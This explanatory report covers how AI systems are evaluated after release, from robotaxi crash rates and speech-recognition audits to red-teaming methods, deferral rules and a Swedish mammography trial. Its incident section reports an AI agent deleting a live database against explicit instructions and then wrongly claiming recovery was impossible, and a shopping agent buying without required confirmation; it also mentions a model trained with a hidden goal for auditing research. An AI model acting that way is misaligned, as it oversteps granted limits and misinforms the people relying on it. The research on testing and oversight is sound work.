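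An average can also hide a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose that driverless cars crash five times as often as people near roadworks, where 1% of driving takes place, and 85% less often everywhere else (invented figures). If people crash equally often in both places, the driverless cars' overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.20 of the human rate. They would crash 80% less often overall and still be a serious danger to road workers. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one flaw can lead several of them into the same road closure.

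If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban will expose some passengers who switch to a human driver to a higher risk. Nobody can tell from the street figures whether they are safer there. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states. The California halt was the second there in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

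The crash analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers the company compares its cars with. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, but in one of the four, Austin, the cars had the higher crash rate. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

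### Who bears the failures

In a 2020 audit, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong on average for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not fully explain it. At these rates, people who dictate messages or rely on automatic captions would have to correct nearly twice as many words when the speaker is Black.

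In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts they examined. This happened more often with recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, who tend to pause for longer. A fluent invented sentence is usually harder to notice than a misspelt word, and it may end up in a medical record.

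Better training data can reduce such errors. For a competition at the Interspeech 2025 conference, the Speech Accessibility Project supplied more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The winning team's system got about 8% of words wrong on average, but some speakers are much harder to understand than others. The competition did not test whether commercial products have improved as much.

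The eye-screening check in India also found that the system rejected 32.5% of pictures from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that don't open fully may be the reason. Measuring accuracy only on clear pictures would have missed this difference. By contrast, Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the new sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group.

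### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can check whether a program works, so software seems easier to evaluate. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and counts its patch (a proposed code change) as a success if the project's tests pass. The maintainers who run the project also have to read and look after the code for years.

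In March 2026, METR, which ran the experiments with experienced programmers, reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Some of the rejected patches were poorly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

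Maintainers are also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after a review. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. But a company that used the benchmark score to estimate how much work an agent would save its reviewers would have expected about twice as many usable patches as it would have received.

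### Three incidents

Reports of single failures contain details that averages leave out. Rabanser and colleagues cite three well-known cases as examples of the gap between benchmark results and real use.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. The agent could ignore his instruction only because it had permission to delete live data. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Some developers in Pan and colleagues' interviews had already ruled out this kind of accident by giving their agents read-only access.

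As a safeguard, OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to ask for confirmation before buying anything. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it ordered a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first.

In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The chatbot could not buy or delete anything, but business owners had good reason to believe its answers because they appeared on an official website. People who ask such questions usually don't know the law, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake.

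None of these reports can provide a failure rate, because that would require knowing how often the agent had worked with live databases, or how many legal questions the chatbot had answered, and how many of the other attempts had also gone wrong. One deletion by Replit's agent would be alarming if it had handled a thousand similar projects, but a very rare accident if it had handled ten million. Published cases are also unrepresentative, because reporters look for failures, victims are more likely to speak up about a lost database than a small error, and a shopkeeper who follows bad legal advice may never find out that it was wrong.

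A single case can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also show a developer what to fix, and the Replit case needed a different fix from the other two.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation: outsiders test a system on their own data | Epic's sepsis model at Michigan | Different results at other sites or after an update |
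| Monitoring: the operator or its partners track results after release | Eye screening in India, Waymo's crash record | Harm that the chosen measure leaves out, such as near misses or unnecessary trips |
| Audit: testers compare how well a system serves different groups | Speech recognition | Groups missing from the sample, and people who have stopped using the system |
| Incident report: someone describes a single failure | Replit's deleted database | All the successes, and failures that nobody noticed or published |

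Outsiders have less reason than operators to overstate how well a system works, but their access to data is limited. An operator has far more data and can follow a system through its updates, but it also chooses what to measure. Operators could partly solve this problem by publishing their raw records, so that others can choose a different measure.

All four designs share a more basic limitation, which is that they show how a system performs but not what would have happened to the same people without it. Estimating that requires a comparison group, preferably assigned at random, as in the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. Such trials are rare for medical language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found 11,628 papers on the subject from January 2023 to June 2026, of which 84 were randomised trials.

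Those trials also tended to study old models. Half of them tested a model released at least 21 months before publication, and 62% tested one from a family that its developer no longer updated. Trials of models still under development were no further behind than other kinds of study, although there were only 22 of them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of a trial. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify the version, so a hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the version it is about to buy.

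## Studies of people finding and repairing weaknesses

Nurses in Thailand, hospitals using Epic's sepsis model and Replit's customer all discovered weaknesses after release. People can also help developers find weaknesses earlier. Most controlled studies of how people do this date from 2019 to 2022 and tested models far weaker than today's. The failure rates they report are out of date, but their comparisons of ways to search for weaknesses are still useful.

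### Testing one ability at a time

Software engineers often test what a program does without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires and tries up to three kinds of test on each. For example, a model that rates text as positive, neutral or negative needs to understand negation and cope with typing errors.

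| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't matter | Swapping one city for another leaves the rating the same |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make the rating more positive |

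Testers can run invariance and directional tests on unlabelled customer messages. Templates turn one sentence into hundreds by swapping in other words.

In late 2019, Google's commercial service failed 54% of the tests with sentences like "The food is not poor", and Amazon's failed 29%. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 85% of the tests in which the negation came last, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

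Ribeiro and colleagues then had 18 people with experience in language processing test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Participants had two hours, including instructions. Each row of the table gives the averages for six people.

| Help | Tests written | Cases per test | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
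| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the additional bugs were found with the list, which is only a page of suggestions. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, and someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings. The method also helped experts. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service found many previously unknown bugs, even though customers had been reporting problems for years.

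### Searching with a language model

Writing tests by hand is slow. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced, a language model writes them and a person judges them:

1. The user starts with a few tests on one topic.
2. The language model, GPT-3 in these experiments, writes dozens of similar ones. The software runs them on the model under test and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
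3. The user keeps the valid tests and sorts them into subtopics.
4. GPT-3 uses these as examples for the next batch.

One user began with "This is not good", which the tested model correctly rated negative. Three suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without technical training tested a filter for toxic comments and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they wrote comments by hand. They always worked by hand first, so practice may explain some of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. These rates don't measure how much harm the failures would do.

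Training a model on its failures can fix them but also create new ones. After being retrained to stop labelling neutral sentences about immigration as negative, one model also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. AdaTest users therefore search for new failures after each repair and retrain on what they find. This raised the accuracy of the model that compares questions from 44.4% to 53.8% on a harder, unfamiliar set of question pairs, while training once on CheckList's template sentences lowered it to 32.9%. Both repairs lowered the model's score on the ordinary test by a little under one point.

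Users stopped when new failures became hard to find, which is weak evidence that few remained. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a similar tool, CoDev, which quickly revealed about five more types of bug per concept in a model already "debugged" with AdaTest.

### Examples written to fool the model

Developers can also pay people to attack a model and then train it on the attacks that work. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes three rounds of this process. The model read a passage and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers composed statements to fool the model, saw its answer at once and could keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of attempts. Other people checked that the writer's answer was right. The team then trained a stronger model on the collected examples and began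 again.

Writers fooled the first model with 18% of their statements, and the two later models with 8% and 9%. Training on statements from all three rounds raised one model's accuracy on such statements from 33%, which is no better than guessing, to 54%. Its accuracy on two ordinary tests changed by less than half a percentage point.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform, *Dynabench*. They argue that when a system does critical work, the worst case matters more than the average case. But statements that fool a model are not a fair sample of what users write, and researchers disagree about whether training on them helps with ordinary inputs.

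Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions about the same passages, either normally or with a bonus for fooling a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than those trained on normal questions on other adversarial tests, but usually worse on 12 data sets from other sources. BERT models trained on normal questions scored significantly higher on nine of the 12, and more than ten points higher on six.

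The bonus seems to have narrowed the range of questions workers asked. Those who tried to fool BERT asked less often about dates and people, which BERT probably handled well, and more often about numbers. Training on a random selection of their questions worked better than training only on the ones that fooled BERT.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of adversarial data collection was too few. Over 20 rounds, they collected 11,000 statements written to fool a model and 11,000 written normally. They tested the trained models on about 1,000 statements by experts who were not trying to fool any model. The model trained on normal data did better after the first four rounds, but then the benefit of adding normal data levelled off. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors,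 perhaps because writers had to keep looking for new weaknesses as the model improved.

The two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten paragraphs, so they showed that many rounds can cover a small area thoroughly. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a single round helps with unfamiliar text, and it mostly didn't. A developer with a narrow task and money for many rounds has some reason to try the method, but one who expects varied inputs should also train and test on ordinary data.

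### Training on disagreement

When people disagree about a picture, developers usually keep one label and discard the others. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead trained classifiers on the share of people who chose each category. They collected about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures.

Suppose 30 of 50 people see a cat and 20 see a dog. With the single label "cat", the penalty in training is −ln p(cat), where p(cat) is the probability the model gives to "cat". With the full spread of labels, the penalty is −[0.6 ln p(cat) + 0.4 ln p(dog)].

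| Model's answer | Penalty with the label "cat" | Penalty with the 60/40 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The single label rewards near-certainty about a picture that divides people, while the spread rewards a model for being as unsure as they are.

Average accuracy across eight network designs rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar ones, where, for example, a gazelle counted as a deer. The models also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which would make their warnings more useful. Peterson and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks.

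Asking many people also corrects wrong labels, which could explain part of such gains. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from that of using the full spread of judgements. They used pictures of digits, with about six judgements each. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, training on the new majority label changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, depending on the network. Using the full spread added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. The main benefit was a much closer match between the networks' probabilities and people's.

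A model could supply the spread of labels more cheaply, but it may not match human judgement. In a set of artificially blended digits, the model-made labels disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pictures. Networks trained on those labels were hardly less confident on pictures that people were unsure about. Pavlovic and colleagues used small networks and warn against applying their results to photographs, medicine or language. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), however, reports that accuracy stayed level or improved on two text datasets and one image dataset.

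Raters sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong, not because the question is ambiguous. Training a model on the four raters' answers to the *Humanity's First Exam* question about an invented event would teach it to be 75% confident in a wrong answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Tocchetti and colleagues propose looking for weaknesses in cases the model gets right. A model that relies on the wrong feature also does so on the data developers already have, so they don't need data from the new setting to find the problem. A doctor who knew that the pneumonia model relied on hospital markers in X-rays could have predicted that it might fail at another hospital without seeing any X-rays from there.

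The proposal has three steps. Developers first use explanation methods, such as heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer, to find out which features the model relies on. They then collect the features people would expect it to use, from existing texts, paid online tasks or purpose-built games. Finally, they compare the two sets of features, either by hand with an interactive tool or with automated reasoning.

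This was a research agenda that Tocchetti and colleagues did not test. They found a few teams that had trained models to match human reasoning, assuming this makes the models more robust. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reviews a related practice for text, in which people read explanations of a model and give feedback to repair it.

Explanations help people find a model's weaknesses only if they are accurate and people read them correctly. In 2017, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could produce a very different heat map while the model's answer stayed the same. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned parameters with random ones and found that some methods still drew almost the same map, so maps from those methods can't reveal what the model has learned.

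Adebayo and colleagues later tested whether explanations help people find weaknesses in models, the use Tocchetti and colleagues have in mind. In a 2020 experiment, participants mostly failed to recognise defective models from heat maps and relied on the models' answers instead. A 2022 study found three types of explanation ineffective at exposing shortcuts the user didn't already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also pointed to shortcuts that the model did not use.

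Even an accurate map can be ambiguous. If it highlights a mole, the model may be using the mole's colour, outline or texture. Tocchetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for explanations that use concepts people recognise. An unexpected feature may also be a real sign of disease that doctors have overlooked.

A mismatch is therefore best treated as a suspicion to test. The doctor could erase the marker from the old X-rays and see whether the answers change. This is one of CheckList's invariance tests, and it still requires no data from the new hospital.

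### Audits by users and by AI agents

Users sometimes find weaknesses without being asked to look for them. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. The company tested the system and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. In 2021, it stopped cropping most photos automatically.

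In 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for auditing a widely used toxicity filter. The participants rediscovered problems that experts had reported and found new ones, such as the filter flagging slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

The AdaTest experiment suggests that it matters who does the auditing. Its non-expert testers, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political comments that the filter wrongly called toxic. Each tester wrote comments for their own side and for the other. Raters from the side a comment was meant to represent were half as likely to say they might post it if an outsider had written it. Only six raters took part, but the result suggests that developers may misjudge what people in other groups would say.

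A later system, WeAudit (2025), by Wesley Deng and colleagues, helps users compare a model's outputs, discuss them and write reports that developers can act on. The team evaluated it in a three-week study with users and in interviews with AI practitioners. The evaluation describes how such audits work but does not compare how many failures they find with how many other methods find.

AI agents can now run whole investigations. In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded. That July, the company reported that an AI agent investigating the same model had found the goal in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of what they can find today.

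Some of the human contributions in the older studies are losing their value. A current language model can easily write a list of abilities to test. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that people sorted failures into patterns and tested hypotheses about them in AdaTest++, a 2023 successor to AdaTest. An investigating agent does both of these tasks.

People still have to decide what counts as a failure. GPT-3 once generated a test that said "I'm tired of being silenced" should not be rated negative, and the user rejected it. Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, but they may be no better than the political testers at representing the views of a group they don't belong to. None of these experiments tested this.

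## Trials of safeguards in working systems

Testing never finds every weakness, so developers also need ways to limit the harm from those that remain. One way is deferral, or passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Two of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did this by sending low-confidence responses to experts.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person takes time and money, so it makes sense only when a mistake would probably cost more. C. K. Chow turned this into a rule in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and asking a person cost c. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. Answering is therefore cheaper than asking when

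p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact value for p, only whether it is above the threshold. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system acts the same way whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of asking can also vary from case to case. A hospital system might ask more readily while a specialist is on duty.

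Chow's rule includes the cost of asking a person but not the chance that the person is wrong. Suppose a wrong decision costs £100 and a reviewer's time costs £5 per case (invented figures). If reviewers are always right, the system should answer whenever it is more than 95% sure. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, asking costs £15 on average, including their mistakes, and the threshold falls to 85%.

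Even this version assumes that people are equally good at every case. Systems that learn when to defer drop this assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard design, in which one part of the model predicts the answer and another decides who should answer. Training penalises the whole system whenever the chosen decision-maker is wrong. Ideally, the system defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. It might therefore defer to a radiologist who knows the patient's history even when the model's confidence is 90%, but keep a case at 60% confidence because radiologists do even worse on it.

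To learn when to defer to an expert, a system needs training cases that include the experts' own answers, and it then adapts to those experts. But experts' performance changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The system Mou and colleagues built tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when the expert seems to be tiring. It beat standard learned deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated. In practice, the system can track an expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers, and only after someone has verified the decisions.

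### Deferral after a shift

Most work on learned deferral also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, lists a fixed distribution of cases in use among its assumptions. Suppose a system decides the cases in which its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to people. If the inputs change so that the system is confident more often but less accurate, it will pass fewer cases to people even though it makes more mistakes.

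| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system decides | 80% | 90% |
| Its accuracy on them | 98% | 85% |
| People's accuracy on the rest | 90% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 90 = 96.4% | 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 90 = 85.5% |
| Wrong decisions per 10,000 cases | 360 | 1,450 |

Wrong decisions quadruple while the number of cases that reach a person halves. A manager who tracks only the reviewers' workload might think the system has improved. People who would get 90% of all the cases right on their own would now do better without the system.

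The simplest protection is to have people also check a random sample of the confident decisions, as the two agent teams did. In a sample of 200, the checkers would expect to find four mistakes before the shift and 30 after it.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) calculate how accurate a model could be if it always withheld its wrong answers first. A model that is right on 85% of cases could answer those 85% without a mistake. If it had to answer 90%, its accuracy on them would be 85/90, or 94.4%. Real models fall short of this limit, and they trace the gap to ambiguous cases, models that are too weak, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small test sets, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

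They also show that the usual correction for overconfidence does little to close the gap, because it rescales the scores without changing their order. In the worked example, rescaling would still help if the developers had labelled cases from the new setting, because with lower scores the system would send more cases to people. But it would be no better at choosing which ones, because that depends on discrimination.

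### Breast screening in Sweden

One division of labour between AI and specialists has passed a large randomised trial. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

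1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination got the standard two readings.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the pictures unaided and then looked at marks the software had placed on suspicious areas.
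4. Radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the software was obviously wrong.

The AI thus never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. It decided how much human attention each examination received.

In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, 92% of examinations in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in that group than in the other (46,345 compared with 83,231). Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Those with scores of 1 to 7, about three quarters of the total, contained six.

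The developers had calibrated the software to give each score to roughly a tenth of examinations. In Sweden, only 7% received a score of 10, so fewer examinations than expected needed double reading. If 15% of women at another clinic received that score, the same rule would require more radiologists than planned.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the number of readings from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and the number of interval cancers from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

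| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

ecancer presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

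The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises the percentage too. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found later without AI, and finding such cancers earlier is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade and so more likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers were just found earlier.

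In the interim results, Lång and colleagues saw no sign that radiologists trusted the AI too much, because the rate of false alarms did not change. This is weak evidence, since a radiologist who relies on a low score would miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. Interval cancers are a better check, and they did not increase noticeably.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also tested the routing, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them increased cancer detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women in routine screening that also found higher cancer detection with AI (6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without), at similar recall rates.

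*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which examinations that the AI rated as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist seeing them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women, this procedure reduced the workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. Clearing women automatically can't cause recalls, so the increase must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support.

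### A different conversation with the same model

Developers can also intervene before a person makes a decision. In the Oxford medical study, people using chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone, partly because users left out important details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better instructions to the model could make such conversations more useful.

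The participants were American users of the Google Health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. They all used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same app. For the control group, the model had hidden instructions to do little more than answer health questions, avoid giving medical advice and keep a summary for the visit. For the others, the instructions set out a sequence in which the model gathered some background, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, answered general questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote the summary, leaving the diagnosis to the doctor.

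| | Structured assistant | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Users who felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Users confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The difference in safety was not statistically significant, but the other differences were, so changing only the instructions can make a difference that users notice. A company would have missed this effect if it had compared only models.

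It is still unknown whether the appointments went better. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician. About 72% of those who had used the structured assistant had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69% of the control group. Users' sense of being prepared is also a poor measure of how well they were prepared, because their ratings showed no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations.

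The trial randomly assigned 5,960 people, but the analysis covers only the 802 who later had a relevant conversation, 135 of them in the control group. This weakens the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups. For example, 35% of conversations with the structured assistant were about specialist appointments, compared with 23% in the control group. All the researchers worked at Google, whose parent company paid for the study.

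### Showing uncertainty

A system can also indicate how far to trust its answers. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones unless the wording reflected the model's confidence. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers themselves. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw the first-person wording still accepted some wrong answers.

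Another method is to show a prediction set, a short list of possible answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a rate of 90%, conformal prediction, the usual technique, works like this:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model has not trained on, and record the probability it gives to the right answer in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and note the 90th. Suppose it is 0.08.
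3. For each new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.08.

An easy picture might produce the list "cat", and a blurred one "cat, fox, dog". The length of the list shows how uncertain the prediction is, so the user does not have to interpret a percentage. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one produces long lists. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the lists may contain the right answer much less often for one group of users. It also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the original 99, so it is unreliable if that distribution shifts.

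Experiments with people have had mixed results. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The same year, Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets with displays of the model's top answer or top few answers. The sets helped more than the other displays on pictures unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short, but they were no better and sometimes worse on easy pictures.

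Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez asked whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the set an AI system suggests. In their study of 2,751 people, those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could overrule it. But the participants were labelling pictures, and a doctor who could not enter a diagnosis missing from the set would be in a much worse position after a distribution shift.

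### Updates that break users' expectations

Over time, users learn where a system tends to fail and check those cases. An update can make this knowledge out of date. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930 (invented figures). The new version corrects 70 old mistakes but makes 40 new ones on cases that users had learned to trust. Total errors fall from 100 to 70, but if users caught 90 of the old errors and catch none of the new ones, uncaught errors rise from 10 to at least 40.

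In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues defined the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%. The researchers had people work with an AI system whose mistakes followed a learnable pattern. After an update that made the system more accurate but changed where it made mistakes, the people and the system together did worse.

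Bansal and colleagues also proposed a training method that reduces such surprises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right.

A larger λ penalises new mistakes more heavily, which usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Developers can therefore choose how much improvement to give up to preserve users' habits. Giving up some improvement makes most sense for experienced users, since new users have not yet formed habits.

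In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple found that updated language models also failed on some cases their predecessors had got right, even when they scored higher overall. Extra training to keep the versions compatible prevented up to 40% of these new failures in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

A change in behaviour can also look like a loss of ability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers within three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither could do the task. The update would still have broken software that relied on the old answers.

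### What people do when the system is wrong

In the deferral example, people are right 90% of the time whatever the system does. Most simulations of deferral make a similar assumption. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which of its possible causes to treat: pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

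An AI system estimated how likely each condition was. The analysis concentrates on the conditions where it was wrong, or where the deferral version hid its estimate. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, and 50% of the time when shown the wrong estimates. This drop is an example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

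A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates, which restored some of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without any AI, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

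The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong estimate. No confidence score could do that, so a real system would probably do worse. Tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison, because all the clinicians handled their cases without AI first.

People's accuracy also depends on what the system tells them when it defers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, people were considerably more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. There the system withheld its whole prediction for a case, whereas the clinicians saw estimates for some conditions but not others.

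Experience gives a little protection against automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The Swedish trial avoided harm on this scale, possibly because its software was wrong less often.

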